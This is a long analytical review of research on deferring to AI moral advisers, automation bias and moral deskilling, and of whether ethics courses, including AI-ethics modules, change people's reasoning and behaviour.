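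The officer needs grounds for thinking the adviser's moral judgement is more reliable than her own, and she will seldom have them when the adviser is a machine. The chatbot's advice is acceptable because almost everyone agrees that people deserve a hearing, and any experienced colleague could confirm it. But people disagree about how much hardship an agency may cause to prevent a given amount of fraud, so Sliwa's point about controversy applies there.

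Ethics education should therefore make people better at choosing when to defer, even if they defer just as often as before. The officer needs to recognise that the fraud flag implies a moral recommendation, ask what evidence supports trusting the adviser on that point, and know where her own judgement tends to fail.

### Following the system against one's own evidence

The cleaner's file also contains a letter from her employer that explains the varying deposits. If the officer approves the suspension without opening the file, she shows weak automation bias. If the officer reads the letter, concludes that the deposits are probably innocent and approves the suspension anyway, she shows strong automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence, because the user should have looked, and they object to the strong form for other reasons.

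They accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people at a task that people cannot check in a reasonable time. The officer can check, but whether she should trust her own reading over the flag depends on whether the program had already taken the letter into account. Suppose that 80 of every 100 flagged claimants have hidden income, and that the program does not use letters. Letters like this one are in the files of four of the 80 and ten of the 20 innocent claimants. Of the 14 flagged claimants with a letter, ten are innocent, so the cleaner is probably innocent (71%) even though the flag is right 80% of the time. If the program had used the letters, and 80% of the flagged claimants who had one still turned out to have hidden income, the officer would have good reason to trust the flag. She cannot work out which of these cases applies just from knowing that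 the system is usually right.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues as evidence that people override their own assessments. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. But in the experiments on moral dilemmas, it made little difference whether people thought the advice came from a machine or a human.

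One moral objection that Jovchevski and colleagues raise concerns autonomy, which they understand as acting on one's own beliefs and values. In their example, an experienced radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a patient with a long history of smoking. He knows that both are warning signs, but he goes against his own judgement and discharges the patient because the software labelled the nodule benign. They admit that the objection is weaker when someone is undecided and trusts the system because of its record, since this can be a reasoned choice. But they argue that such trust becomes suspect when it doesn't change as errors accumulate.

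Jovchevski and colleagues have another objection, which applies however confident the user is. Institutions keep a person in charge of grave decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons that bear on the individual case and answer for the result. If the cleaner asks why her payments stopped, an officer who deferred can say only that there was evidence in her favour but the system has a good record. That record is a reason to trust the system, but it does not show whether this suspension was fair to her. The argument seems right, and it still allows the officer to follow the system once she has considered the letter and can explain why it did not change her mind. Jovchevski and colleagues also find an error by an officer who defers more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to decide. This is harder to accept from the cleaner's side, because she loses the money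 either way and with an officer she at least has someone to complain to.

### Advisers that ask questions

If the danger is that people accept a machine's verdict, developers could build machines that don't give one. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) proposes this for artificial moral advisers, AI systems meant to help people become morally better. An adviser acting as an authority tells the user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. One acting as a source of inspiration asks her why she might choose the pizza, or points out which moral doctrine her answer follows, and leaves the decision to her.

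They share Hills's view that people have to reach moral understanding for themselves. They also observe that a person can learn from a remark even if the speaker is unreliable. In their example, a biologist has a colleague who always jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke prompts her to check for herself, and she finds a real mistake that the colleague knew nothing about. An adviser that only prompts people to think therefore needs less proof of good moral judgement than one that tells them what to do.

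Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer the Socratic adviser, a design Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. It would ask for the user's reasons, challenge vague terms and factual mistakes, and point out contradictions. Systems that apply values the user entered in advance give her no occasion to question those values. They also cite the philosopher Fileva, who argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, since a community is more likely to find the moral truth if all its members do so. Machines make this concern more serious because a thousand officers who consult the same chatbot can all repeat its mistake, whereas some mistakes would cancel out if each officer asked a different friend.

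Questions can also imply a verdict. Most people can tell what the speaker thinks from "Are you sure you want the steak?", and in the AdviceAI experiments even a recommendation without reasons shifted people's answers. For the questions to work, users have to find them worth answering but not read them as hints. Jovchevski and colleagues propose similar prompts for decision software, but concede that people may come to treat them as a formality.

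The most serious objection comes from Sliwa, although she does not discuss machines. She argues that people with biased judgement may be better off not reflecting further on good advice, because reflection gives them a chance to talk themselves out of it. The officer with the bad audit could fluently tell a Socratic adviser that the deposits are irregular, that the letter could be a forgery, and that fraud takes money from honest claimants. These answers are consistent with one another, and the officer may end the conversation more confident in her mistaken judgement. A plain instruction to hear the cleaner first would protect the cleaner better.

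A Socratic adviser would also try to detect the officer's bias, but its value would again depend on its reliability. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai judge advisers mainly by whether they improve people's motives, but this standard does not help a claimant who loses her rent money while the officer is still improving. One option is to use the Socratic questions in training, on closed cases, and to give officers firm instructions on live cases where a known bias is likely.

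### The moral deskilling argument

Even good advice might do harm over time if people lost the ability to make moral decisions without it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss moral deskilling, and Landes, Voinea and Uszkai draw on her 2015 paper to set out the argument. Its premise is that people acquire moral skill by practising enough under the right conditions. This is plausible, and Hills relies on much the same idea.

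Vallor argues that applying any moral rule takes judgement, so even a Kantian or a utilitarian has to notice which features of a situation matter and interpret them. People who let a machine solve their moral problems stop practising this, and skills weaken without use, as the sense of direction seems to in people who constantly navigate by GPS. On this argument, habitual reliance on machines will leave people worse at moral judgement, even if the machines' advice is always right.

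Vallor's final premise is that moral skill is valuable in itself because it helps to form a virtuous character. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add that becoming better at cooking or driving could not make up for losing moral skill. Losing other skills can be less serious. Someone who forgets how to read a map, for example, can put the time into learning something more useful.

The argument that deferring to machines erodes moral skill rests on a doubtful premise, that people stop reasoning about moral questions themselves. This is true of an officer who used to weigh each suspension herself and now approves whatever the program recommends, but it may be false of someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel she would otherwise have ignored, or who argues with its answer. How fast moral skill fades without use is also an open question, and the closest recent experiments tested other skills.

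### Working alone after AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in the United States, which recruited 1,222 people and included 1,060 in the analysis. Participants solved fraction problems in two of the experiments and answered reading-comprehension questions in the other. One group could consult GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar, while the control group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

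| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in correct answers was statistically significant each time, but the figures from the first experiment are probably too high. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. Together with exclusions for failing an attention check, this removed 41 people from the control group but only six from the AI group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were poor at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before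 the help began. The effect size fell from 0.42 to 0.19, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

The kind of help people ask for seems to matter. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. This is consistent with the argument for advisers that prompt people to think. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who reported not using it at all did best, at 89%, so the groups may have differed in motivation from the start. Liu and colleagues expect remedies such as Socratic AI to help only slightly, because people will still be tempted to hand over the work.

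The experiments support the claim that people who have just received answers do worse on their own, but they do not show that anyone lost an established skill. The control group had worked through the practice problems unaided, so some or all of the gap may reflect learning that the AI group missed. The final problems also came straight after the practice, and the paper reports no later test of whether the gap lasted.

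Liu and colleagues measured no moral judgements, so applying their results to moral skill takes a further inference. The findings on skipping may be the most relevant, because a hard moral case also takes persistence. But practice may teach less in moral matters. Participants saw the correct solution whenever they got a fraction problem wrong, whereas an officer who suspends the wrong person's payments may never find out, so she may lose less by giving up the practice. Much of moral skill, though, is noticing that there is a problem, and an officer who has stopped looking for unfairness won't know that she has skipped anything, because no one puts the problem on a screen in front of her as the study did with fractions.

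## What ethics courses change in reasoning and behaviour

If people learn moral judgement through practice, an ethics course should be able to provide some of that practice. Researchers began testing this decades before people used chatbots for advice, mostly by measuring students' reasoning with questionnaires. The results are fairly encouraging, but they don't show whether students who reason better also act better.

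### Gains on the Defining Issues Test

In *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985) pooled the results of 55 studies in a meta-analysis. All the studies used the Defining Issues Test, in which people rank the considerations that bear on a moral dilemma. The learners ranged from junior high school pupils to adults, and the programmes lasted from a few hours to a year. Some programmes used group discussion of moral dilemmas, some aimed at psychological development more broadly, and others were courses in social studies and the humanities.

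The dilemma discussions and the psychological programmes both produced modest gains. Every age group improved significantly, but adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people. Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best, so a full year of teaching had no advantage over a single term.

The larger gains among adults are encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach working judges or caseworkers. But part of the improvement may come from teaching to the test. Students who discuss moral dilemmas for ten weeks are practising with the kind of material the test contains. They also hear classmates argue from rights and fairness, and may later rank such considerations higher because they have learned that teachers approve of them.

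### Business ethics courses and a wider set of outcomes

*A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) covered outcomes beyond moral reasoning. It started with about 200 articles and kept only 25 studies, mostly because the others did not report the necessary statistics. These studies supplied 38 separate results from 6,791 people. The average effect size was 0.29, slightly above what researchers usually call small.

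If 100 students take an ethics course and 100 similar students do not, an effect size of 0.29 means that the average student from the course will score higher than about 61 of the other 100 on the same test, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. If the course had no effect, she would score higher than 50. In a randomly chosen pair with one student from each group, the student who took the course will have the better score about 58% of the time. The difference is real, but too small for anyone to tell from one student's answers whether she took the course.

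The average combines very different outcomes, and the courses affected some of them much more than others.

| Outcome | Number of results | People | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | 10 | 1,056 | 0.76 |
| Perceptions of other people's ethical behaviour | 5 | 985 | 0.37 |
| Judging whether an action is ethical | 9 | 2,503 | 0.24 |
| Awareness of ethical issues | 2 | 202 | 0.24 |
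| Perceptions of one's own ethical behaviour | 8 | 1,247 | 0.17 |
| Selecting an ethical action | 2 | 251 | −0.86 |

Moral reasoning improved most. The average effect on the Defining Issues Test alone was 0.63 across seven results. Waples and colleagues adjusted this figure upwards to allow for the test's imprecision, and without the adjustment it would be about 0.55. If scores on the test have a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.55 would add about eight points to a student's score out of 100. On the five-dilemma version, she could gain those eight points by ranking first, in a single dilemma, a principled consideration that she would previously have left unranked.

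The average effect on awareness of ethical issues, the outcome closest to moral sensitivity (another of Rest's four components), was small and came from only two results. Courses seem to do most for the component that researchers test most often, and it is hard to know whether courses teach that component better or the tests detect it better.

The figure of −0.86 is too uncertain to show that ethics courses make people behave worse, because it rests on two results from 251 people. Waples and colleagues label this outcome "ethical behaviors", but they define it as the selection of predicted ethical actions. Their example is a situational judgement test, which typically describes a problem at work and asks what one would do. Choosing an answer on such a test doesn't show that someone would act that way. The small number of results also shows how rarely researchers had tested whether people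 apply what they know, which Waples and colleagues regard as the true goal of ethics teaching.

### What the more effective courses had in common

The effects of individual courses varied widely. From the spread of the results, Waples and colleagues estimated that most courses would have effects between −0.53 and 1.11, so some could lower scores and others could raise them a great deal. They therefore looked for course features associated with larger effects.

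Case-based courses did better than traditional classroom teaching (0.54 against 0.39). Courses with four or more kinds of learning activity averaged 0.55, compared with 0.23 for those with fewer. Courses that taught strategies for working through an ethical problem also averaged 0.55, compared with −0.14 for those that did not. These results fit the view that people acquire moral skill by practising on particular cases, and suggest that lectures on Kant and Mill prepare people poorly for difficult decisions.

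The comparison for strategies is weaker than it looks, though. Waples and colleagues also compared courses that did and didn't cover typical ethical problems, ethical standards, and domains such as integrity and social responsibility. Each time, the courses without the feature supplied five results from 794 people, with an average of −0.14. These are almost certainly the same five results, probably from a few unsuccessful courses that lacked all four features or whose descriptions mentioned none of them, so we can't tell which omission mattered.

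Surprisingly, shorter courses had larger effects. Courses shorter than a month averaged 1.04, courses of one to four months averaged 0.44, and longer ones averaged 0.31. Waples and colleagues therefore recommend short workshops. But three results from workshops or seminars outside universities averaged 1.66, and these are probably among the five results for short courses. If so, the other two average only about 0.38. Short courses would then be no better than long ones, and the high average for the workshops would need another explanation.

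Short courses may have shown larger effects because of who attended them. Effects were larger in groups where most people were 35 or older (1.07) than in groups where most were younger (0.27), and larger in voluntary courses (0.57) than in compulsory ones (0.28). An experienced manager who chooses to spend a weekend on business ethics differs in many ways from a 20-year-old who needs the credits, and their courses differ in more than length. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to short and long versions of the same course. However, both meta-analyses found that teaching beyond about a term brings no larger gains on average.

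Ethics teaching for scientists has had similar results. In *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009) pooled evaluations of 26 programmes and found a modest overall effect that varied with what the courses taught and how. The two reviews are not fully independent, because all five people who wrote the business ethics review also worked on the science review. In a later review of business ethics teaching, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know*, Medeiros, Watts and colleagues criticise the rules requiring ethics education for not specifying how, what or where to teach. Two universities can therefore meet the same requirement with very different courses.

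### How far to trust the averages

Many evaluations of ethics courses have no control group. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, a systematic review, covers 26 studies of medical students and doctors published between 1990 and 2017, and 15 of them lacked one. This makes improvements hard to attribute to the course, because medical students spend much of their training with patients and experienced colleagues, and their answers about ethics might improve over a year without it. Only five of the studies described randomisation, and eight checked results months or years later. One study combined tests before and after the course with a control group and a later follow-up.

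Business ethics studies with stronger designs had larger average effects, although one would expect weak designs to exaggerate the benefits. Studies with a control group and tests before and after the course had an average effect of 0.55, compared with 0.42 for those with both tests but no control group and 0.23 for those that tested only afterwards. Studies whose design the reviewers rated as poor averaged −0.10. Perhaps careful researchers also teach better courses, or choose outcomes like moral reasoning that respond well to teaching. The pattern makes it unlikely that poor design alone produced the gains, but it does not rule out other kinds of bias.

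Publication bias may make the published average effect too high, because a study that finds no benefit is less likely to reach a journal. Waples and colleagues searched a database of dissertations to reduce this problem, and calculated that 17 more results showing no effect would bring the average below 0.20. Seventeen is not a large number given how many universities teach ethics.

Results also depend on the test used. The highest average for any single measure, 1.54, came from the Real Estate Ethics Survey, which originated in a dissertation on compulsory ethics education for people who work in real estate. People who have just taken a course on the dilemmas of one trade will tend to score well on a questionnaire about those dilemmas. Their scores are a reasonable check on whether they learned the material, but reveal little about their moral judgement in other matters.

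*Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals*, another systematic review, examined 27 articles, 16 of which evaluated training in bioethics. Most of the 16 reported improvements in knowledge, attitudes, values or professional competence. The training ranged from discussion forums to acted-out cases and mobile apps. A favourable count like this can be weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes knowing what a code of conduct requires as a success, alongside much more demanding outcomes.

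Hardly any of these evaluations measured behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, point out that Watts and colleagues' 2017 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences did not try to assess it. Almost all the studies available to Watts and colleagues had measured moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of professional standards.

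### Early tests of conduct

Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, looked for direct evidence that university ethics teaching changes conduct and found four usable sets of data. Two came from laboratory studies of honesty, and two from economists' studies of donations to student charities, whose data he could reanalyse. Together they suggested no overall effect, though he thought the research too limited to support a conclusion. He also considered the larger literature on students' self-reported attitudes badly flawed.

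Attempts to improve scientists' conduct have also had disappointing results. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an effort to discourage dubious practices that fall short of fraud. The results did not support the main hypothesis, and the intervention even seemed to encourage researchers to rationalise their behaviour. The paper also cites evidence that training in responsible research can leave people overconfident about handling ethical problems. It suggests that reforming the institutions where scientists work might achieve more than trying to reform individual scientists.

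Overconfidence would be a particular problem among people who supervise automated systems. A benefits officer who has passed an ethics course, and now believes she would notice an unfair suspension of benefits, may feel less need to open the claimant's file. No one has tested whether this happens with automated advice, but if evaluators asked officers how well prepared they felt, they would count her confidence as a success.

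### Students who studied the ethics of meat

Schwitzgebel later ran a much better test with two other philosophers, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is famous for his arguments for vegetarianism. Cokelet and Singer had taught the subject and expected students to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

In 2017, Schwitzgebel and colleagues studied 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that eating meat is wrong, then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch an 11-minute video that included footage from factory farms. The charity groups did the same with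 an article in which Singer argues that people should give away money they would otherwise spend on luxuries. The main lectures covered neither topic.

About a week later, the students answered an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat groups, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students at campus restaurants. They looked at purchases of at least $4.99, which presumably left out most drinks and snacks. In the meat groups, the share of these that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%. In the charity groups, it was 52% both before and after.

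About seven in every 100 such purchases would have contained meat but no longer did. The change in opinion is large enough to account for this. If 14 in every 100 students had newly decided that factory-farmed meat was wrong, and all of them stopped buying meat on campus, purchases with meat would drop by about seven in every 100. But the same figures could arise if many students cut down slightly, including some who had not changed their minds. Because the questionnaire was anonymous, the researchers could not match students' opinions to their purchases.

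The design has some weaknesses. In the spring term, the researchers opened places in paired discussion groups a few at a time, so that chance largely determined which group a student joined, but they could not arrange this in the autumn. They had planned to track what students bought with a $10 voucher, and turned to the purchase records only because too few students redeemed it for any effect to be detectable. They had registered their main hypotheses in advance but could not do so for their analysis of the purchase records. Still, the two groups started at the same level and only one of them changed, which is hard to explain unless the week on meat contributed.

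### Duration and replication

The change lasted at least a few weeks. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reports in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* that meat purchases showed no sign of rising again during the two months of monitoring. That is a long follow-up for an experiment that took up one week of a course, but it is far shorter than the career of a judge or a nurse.

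Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then repeated their experiment. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, they had 730 students in three large classes read and discuss the Rachels article, and showed half of them an advocacy video as well. Meat purchases fell slightly more than in the earlier experiment.

| Group and type of purchase | Contained meat before | Contained meat after |
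|---|---|---|
| First experiment, meat ethics, $4.99 or more | 52% | 45% |
| First experiment, charity ethics, $4.99 or more | 52% | 52% |
| Second experiment, meat ethics, $4.99 or more | 51% | 42% |
| Second experiment, meat ethics, all purchases | 30% | 23% |

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* also mentions an independent experiment by Jalil and colleagues with similar results. The three positive results are reassuring, but all come from university students in southern California, where vegetarian food is easy to find and many students may already have had doubts about meat. Faunalytics, an organisation that studies animal advocacy, reports in its summary *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* that the purchase records in the second experiment covered only 113 students. There is also little other research for comparison. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a paper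 on a later trial of animal-advocacy pamphlets, reports only three previous randomised trials that used records of real meat consumption, and two of those were the education experiments by Jalil's and Schwitzgebel's teams.

### Whether the argument did the work

The first experiment cannot show that reasoning led students to buy less meat. The students had read a one-sided article, although the teaching assistants presented both sides in discussion, and some had watched upsetting footage. Every teaching assistant who led a discussion on meat was a vegetarian, had volunteered for the topic and knew what the researchers were testing. Some of them told students what they ate. Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which part of the teaching changed behaviour. They wanted to test ordinary philosophy classes, which mix arguments with emotion, example and social influence.

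Pledge rates in the second experiment suggest that social influence mattered. The researchers invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and 39% did so. Faunalytics reports that the proportion ranged from none in one discussion group to 81% in another, and that teaching assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason. All the groups had read the same article, so its argument alone is unlikely to explain such large differences, though small groups always vary somewhat by chance.

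This makes it less clear that ethics education will make people more independent of machines. A student who gives up meat because the article persuaded her has used her own judgement, while one who gives it up because an admired teacher is a vegetarian has arguably shown moral deference, though to a person rather than a chatbot. Both look the same in the purchase records. A course on automated decisions could likewise change what officers do by giving them a new authority to follow. Claimants might be better off as a result, but the officers would not necessarily be better at judging when to trust advice.

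### What ethics professors do

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have compared professional ethicists with other academics. Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarise this research as showing that ethicists appear to behave no better than people of similar social background on a wide variety of measures. In one survey, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, yet reported eating it at about the same rate. Ethicists should behave unusually well if studying ethics generally improves behaviour, so these results explain why Schwitzgebel was pessimistic about the students.

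The professors' opinions did not match what they ate, whereas the students' opinions and purchases moved in the same direction. Timing may explain the difference. The researchers tracked purchases in the weeks after the students encountered the argument, when it was fresh and their classmates were discussing it. A professor may have first read it 20 years ago and has had time to become comfortable with eating something she thinks she shouldn't. Students living on campus may also have less settled eating habits than professors who cook for a family.

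The comparison between professors is also observational, and people who chose to become ethicists may have differed from their colleagues from the start. If moral philosophy attracts people who find it hard to behave well, studying it might have improved their behaviour but only brought it up to average. Philosophical training may also change some people's diets, or at least be associated with different ones. More than half the teaching assistants in the Riverside experiment were vegetarians, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues say reflects a high rate of vegetarianism among American doctoral students in philosophy.

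A less flattering explanation is that skill in moral reasoning helps people justify what they were going to do anyway. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite this as a reason for pessimism. An ethicist who wants a steak can think of better excuses than most people, such as the negligible effect of one purchase on a large industry. Similarly, if the officer who explains away a claimant's letter in the earlier example is in a hurry, a better grasp of moral argument might only help her make a more convincing case for whatever the program recommends.

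Waples and colleagues give another reason why good reasoning may not lead to good conduct. They cite the management scholar Linda Treviño, who argues that a manager's level of moral reasoning has little bearing on decisions because so many outside forces act on managers at work. For example, the Canadian lawyers used risk scores they doubted because the scores reduced their own professional risk. Students face few such pressures when buying lunch, since they don't need a supervisor's approval or have a quota to meet.

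### What this implies for advice from machines

The results for meat suggest that a course on one specific practice can change that practice. For a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a session on whether it is fair to stop someone's rent money before reading their file, rather than a general introduction to ethics. Officers would read an argument about that decision, discuss it with colleagues and return to work, where they make it every day.

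There is less reason to expect a general course to have this effect. The students who spent the week on charity studied as much moral philosophy as the others, but their meat purchases did not change. This was despite the similarity between Singer's argument and the case against factory farming, which are both arguments for giving up a pleasure to prevent serious suffering. The result is only weak evidence about general reasoning skill, because a single discussion of charity is not designed to build it, and a longer course with practice on many kinds of case might do better. Still, the claim that a course on Kant will make officers more careful with fraud flags depends on a kind of transfer that these experiments did not find.

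Meat was also an unusually favourable topic. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose it partly because students' opinions about it vary and are probably unstable, and because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less factory-farmed meat. They also wanted choices that are obvious and easy to count, unlike a resolution to be kinder, which is hard to measure, or a resolution to be honest, which leaves room for excuses.

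Opinions about automated advice may be just as open to change as opinions about eating meat, but the other conditions are harder to meet. Students in a cafeteria can see which dishes contain meat, but people cannot tell whether a recommendation is wrong without checking it. The researchers counted each meal without meat as a success, but rejecting a recommendation cannot be counted the same way, because the recommendation may well have been right.

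A course therefore has to teach a practice that is nearly always worth following, such as reading the evidence before looking at the recommendation. An agency could test such a course by copying the Riverside design. It would randomly assign half its officers to a session on the duty to read a claimant's file and the other half to a session on another topic, such as confidentiality. The agency could then check its computer records, rather than ask the officers, to see who opened the files over the following months. It would also need to use later investigations to compare how many wrong flags each group followed and how many correct ones it rejected, because officers who open every file might still approve whatever the program recommends.

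## What courses on the ethics of AI have been shown to change

Courses on the ethics of AI should be more relevant than general ethics courses to the decisions that recruiters and benefits officers make with automated systems. Universities have embraced these courses, but most evaluations measure only students' attitudes toward the subject afterwards. A few assess whether students notice ethical problems or how they would act. No published study appears to have measured how much people rely on an AI system after an ethics course.

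### Enjoyment and self-rated understanding

The least demanding evaluations measure whether students liked the course. *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025) reports a survey on whether students enjoyed a course's ethical content and felt better prepared to join public conversations about AI. *Practising responsibility* (2025), about a university course on ethics in language technology, includes some student reflections. One student wrote that they had started to read articles about AI more critically and to debate its use at home. But the reflections were required coursework, which gave students a reason to be complimentary.

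Some courses are for people who may never build an AI system. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes a course whose participants often reported more confidence and ethical engagement at the end. The researchers had not surveyed them at the start, so they could not measure how much anyone had changed. *We Are AI* (2025) covers a course for the general public and compares participants' answers from before and after it. On a ten-point scale, participants' average rating of their own understanding of responsible AI rose from 4.08 to 6.33 in one class and from 4.19 to 5.89 in another. The first class had only 15 people. Even after the course, most participants still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate.

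### The Amazon case study at Duke

*Assessing Student Learning on AI Ethics Through a Case Study* (Haughey, Mann and Oca, 2026) evaluated a single class at Duke University. The class was based on Amazon's attempt to screen job applicants with a model trained on the résumés of past employees. The model learned to disadvantage women, and Amazon abandoned it. After a lecture, students worked in pairs to train a hiring model on invented résumés, saw that it was biased and tried several ways of reducing the bias.

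The researchers taught the class in a course on ethics in automation and in a machine-learning course. They collected usable answers from 16 ethics students and 21 machine-learning students, who rated their agreement with the same 13 statements from 1 to 5 before and after the class. The study had no comparison group. Average agreement with "I understand what bias in machine learning means" rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Students' average agreement that they could evaluate whether a model is biased rose from 2.6 to 3.8.

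Haughey and colleagues express these changes as normalised gains, the share of the remaining distance to the top of the scale that students covered. A rise from 3 to 4 covers half of the distance to 5, so it counts as a gain of 50%. Students rated themselves, and their ratings showed gains of 68% in understanding bias and 50% in evaluating models. They were not asked to find the bias in an unfamiliar model.

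Students also agreed more, on average, that existing strategies for reducing bias are effective. The researchers count this as an improvement in professional attitudes, and it may encourage future engineers to use the strategies. But the same confidence might lead a recruiter to assume that someone has already fixed the program she uses, and so to trust it more.

### Attitudes after embedded modules

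Many universities now put short ethics modules into ordinary computer science courses. In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, students debate an ethical issue related to the course's technical material. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, observe that these programmes have grown much faster than the evidence that they work.

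The University of Toronto has studied its ethics modules for several years. *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of a 2022 paper by Diane Horton and colleagues, describes an early comparison. In two modules on contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, 217 students argued for the interests of an assigned stakeholder. Another 624 students took a different course without the modules. On a 42-point scale of interest in ethical issues and confidence in handling them, the average rose from 28.1 to 32.4 in the module group and from 27.9 to 28.2 in the other group.

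The final difference had an effect size of about 0.6. The researchers did not assign students at random, and the comparison group included more women, but the two groups began with almost the same scores. The modules therefore plausibly explain the rise. However, the students rated themselves, as at Duke.

The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* describes two later studies by the Toronto team. In 2023 the team concluded that a modest number of modules spread over a degree may be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence. In 2024 it studied students on work placements and found signs that the modules had helped them recognise and handle ethical issues there. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* quotes some of these students, including a data engineer who said that the modules had led to more careful handling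 of personal data. Such accounts tell us more about conduct than a classroom survey does, but they depend on students judging correctly what influenced them, and people in the experiments on moral advice were poor at this.

Kopec and colleagues ran a similar evaluation at Northeastern University, where the modules lasted no more than two class periods. Students rated each statement from 1 to 5 before and after the modules, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 189 students. The study had no comparison group, but the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and included a statement that the teaching should not affect, about how sure students had been of their choice of subject before they enrolled.

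| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design involves values at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Every design choice that the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need to work with experts from many disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure of my choice of subject | 3.63 | 3.71 |

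The irrelevant statement was about how sure students had been in the past, which the modules could not change, yet agreement with it rose by 0.08 points. Agreement that designers should consider moral implications rose by the same amount, so the modules may not have caused that rise. Views about values in design and about the law changed significantly more than agreement with the irrelevant statement. Most students already held the desired attitudes, which left little room for improvement. For example, 64% strongly agreed before the modules that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice.

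Students also said that the modules had made them better at noticing ethical implications (4.13 out of 5). They did not say that the modules had improved their programming (2.58), so they were not agreeing with every positive statement about the course. But they could still have overrated their ability to notice ethical implications.

A larger survey raises some concern about what these courses teach. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals in the United States. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and of how able they felt to act. They also had stronger techno-solutionist beliefs, meaning they were more inclined to think technology alone can solve social problems. The researchers surveyed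 each person only once, so the courses may not have caused either difference.

*Raising Algorithm Bias Awareness Among Computer Science Students* (Ramachandran, Cutchin and Fu, 2021) reports another survey, of 782 computer science students. It found that 83% agreed that engineers can create biased algorithms, and 92% expected AI algorithms to improve over time. Both beliefs may be true, and someone who holds both could accept that automated systems are often unfair and still trust the latest version.

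### Noticing problems and changing one's mind

Noticing that a recommendation raises a moral question is a different skill from having the right attitude to technology. Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, tried to teach 45 science and engineering undergraduates to notice such questions in a session of about 75 minutes. Students worked in groups with several AI agents, each arguing from a different ethical outlook. The students listed the people a technology might affect, wrote reviews of it from those people's points of view, and then discussed its problems and possible solutions.

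Seo and colleagues report that the session improved ethical sensitivity. But students in the exercise are told to look for problems, whereas a recruiter working through a list of scores is not. The students also heard some of the moral arguments from a chatbot, GPT-4o. We don't know whether learning ethics this way makes people more critical of a chatbot's moral advice or more used to taking it.

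Wiese and Magana (2024), in *Applied Ethics via Encouraging Intuitive Reflection and Deliberate Discourse*, studied whether students change their decisions. In one class at Purdue University, students considered a case in which a developer discovers, just before release, that her property-investment software favours affluent buyers. She can release it to help her struggling company, or delay it to reduce the bias. Students wrote down their gut reaction, listed the relevant facts and discussed the case with classmates.

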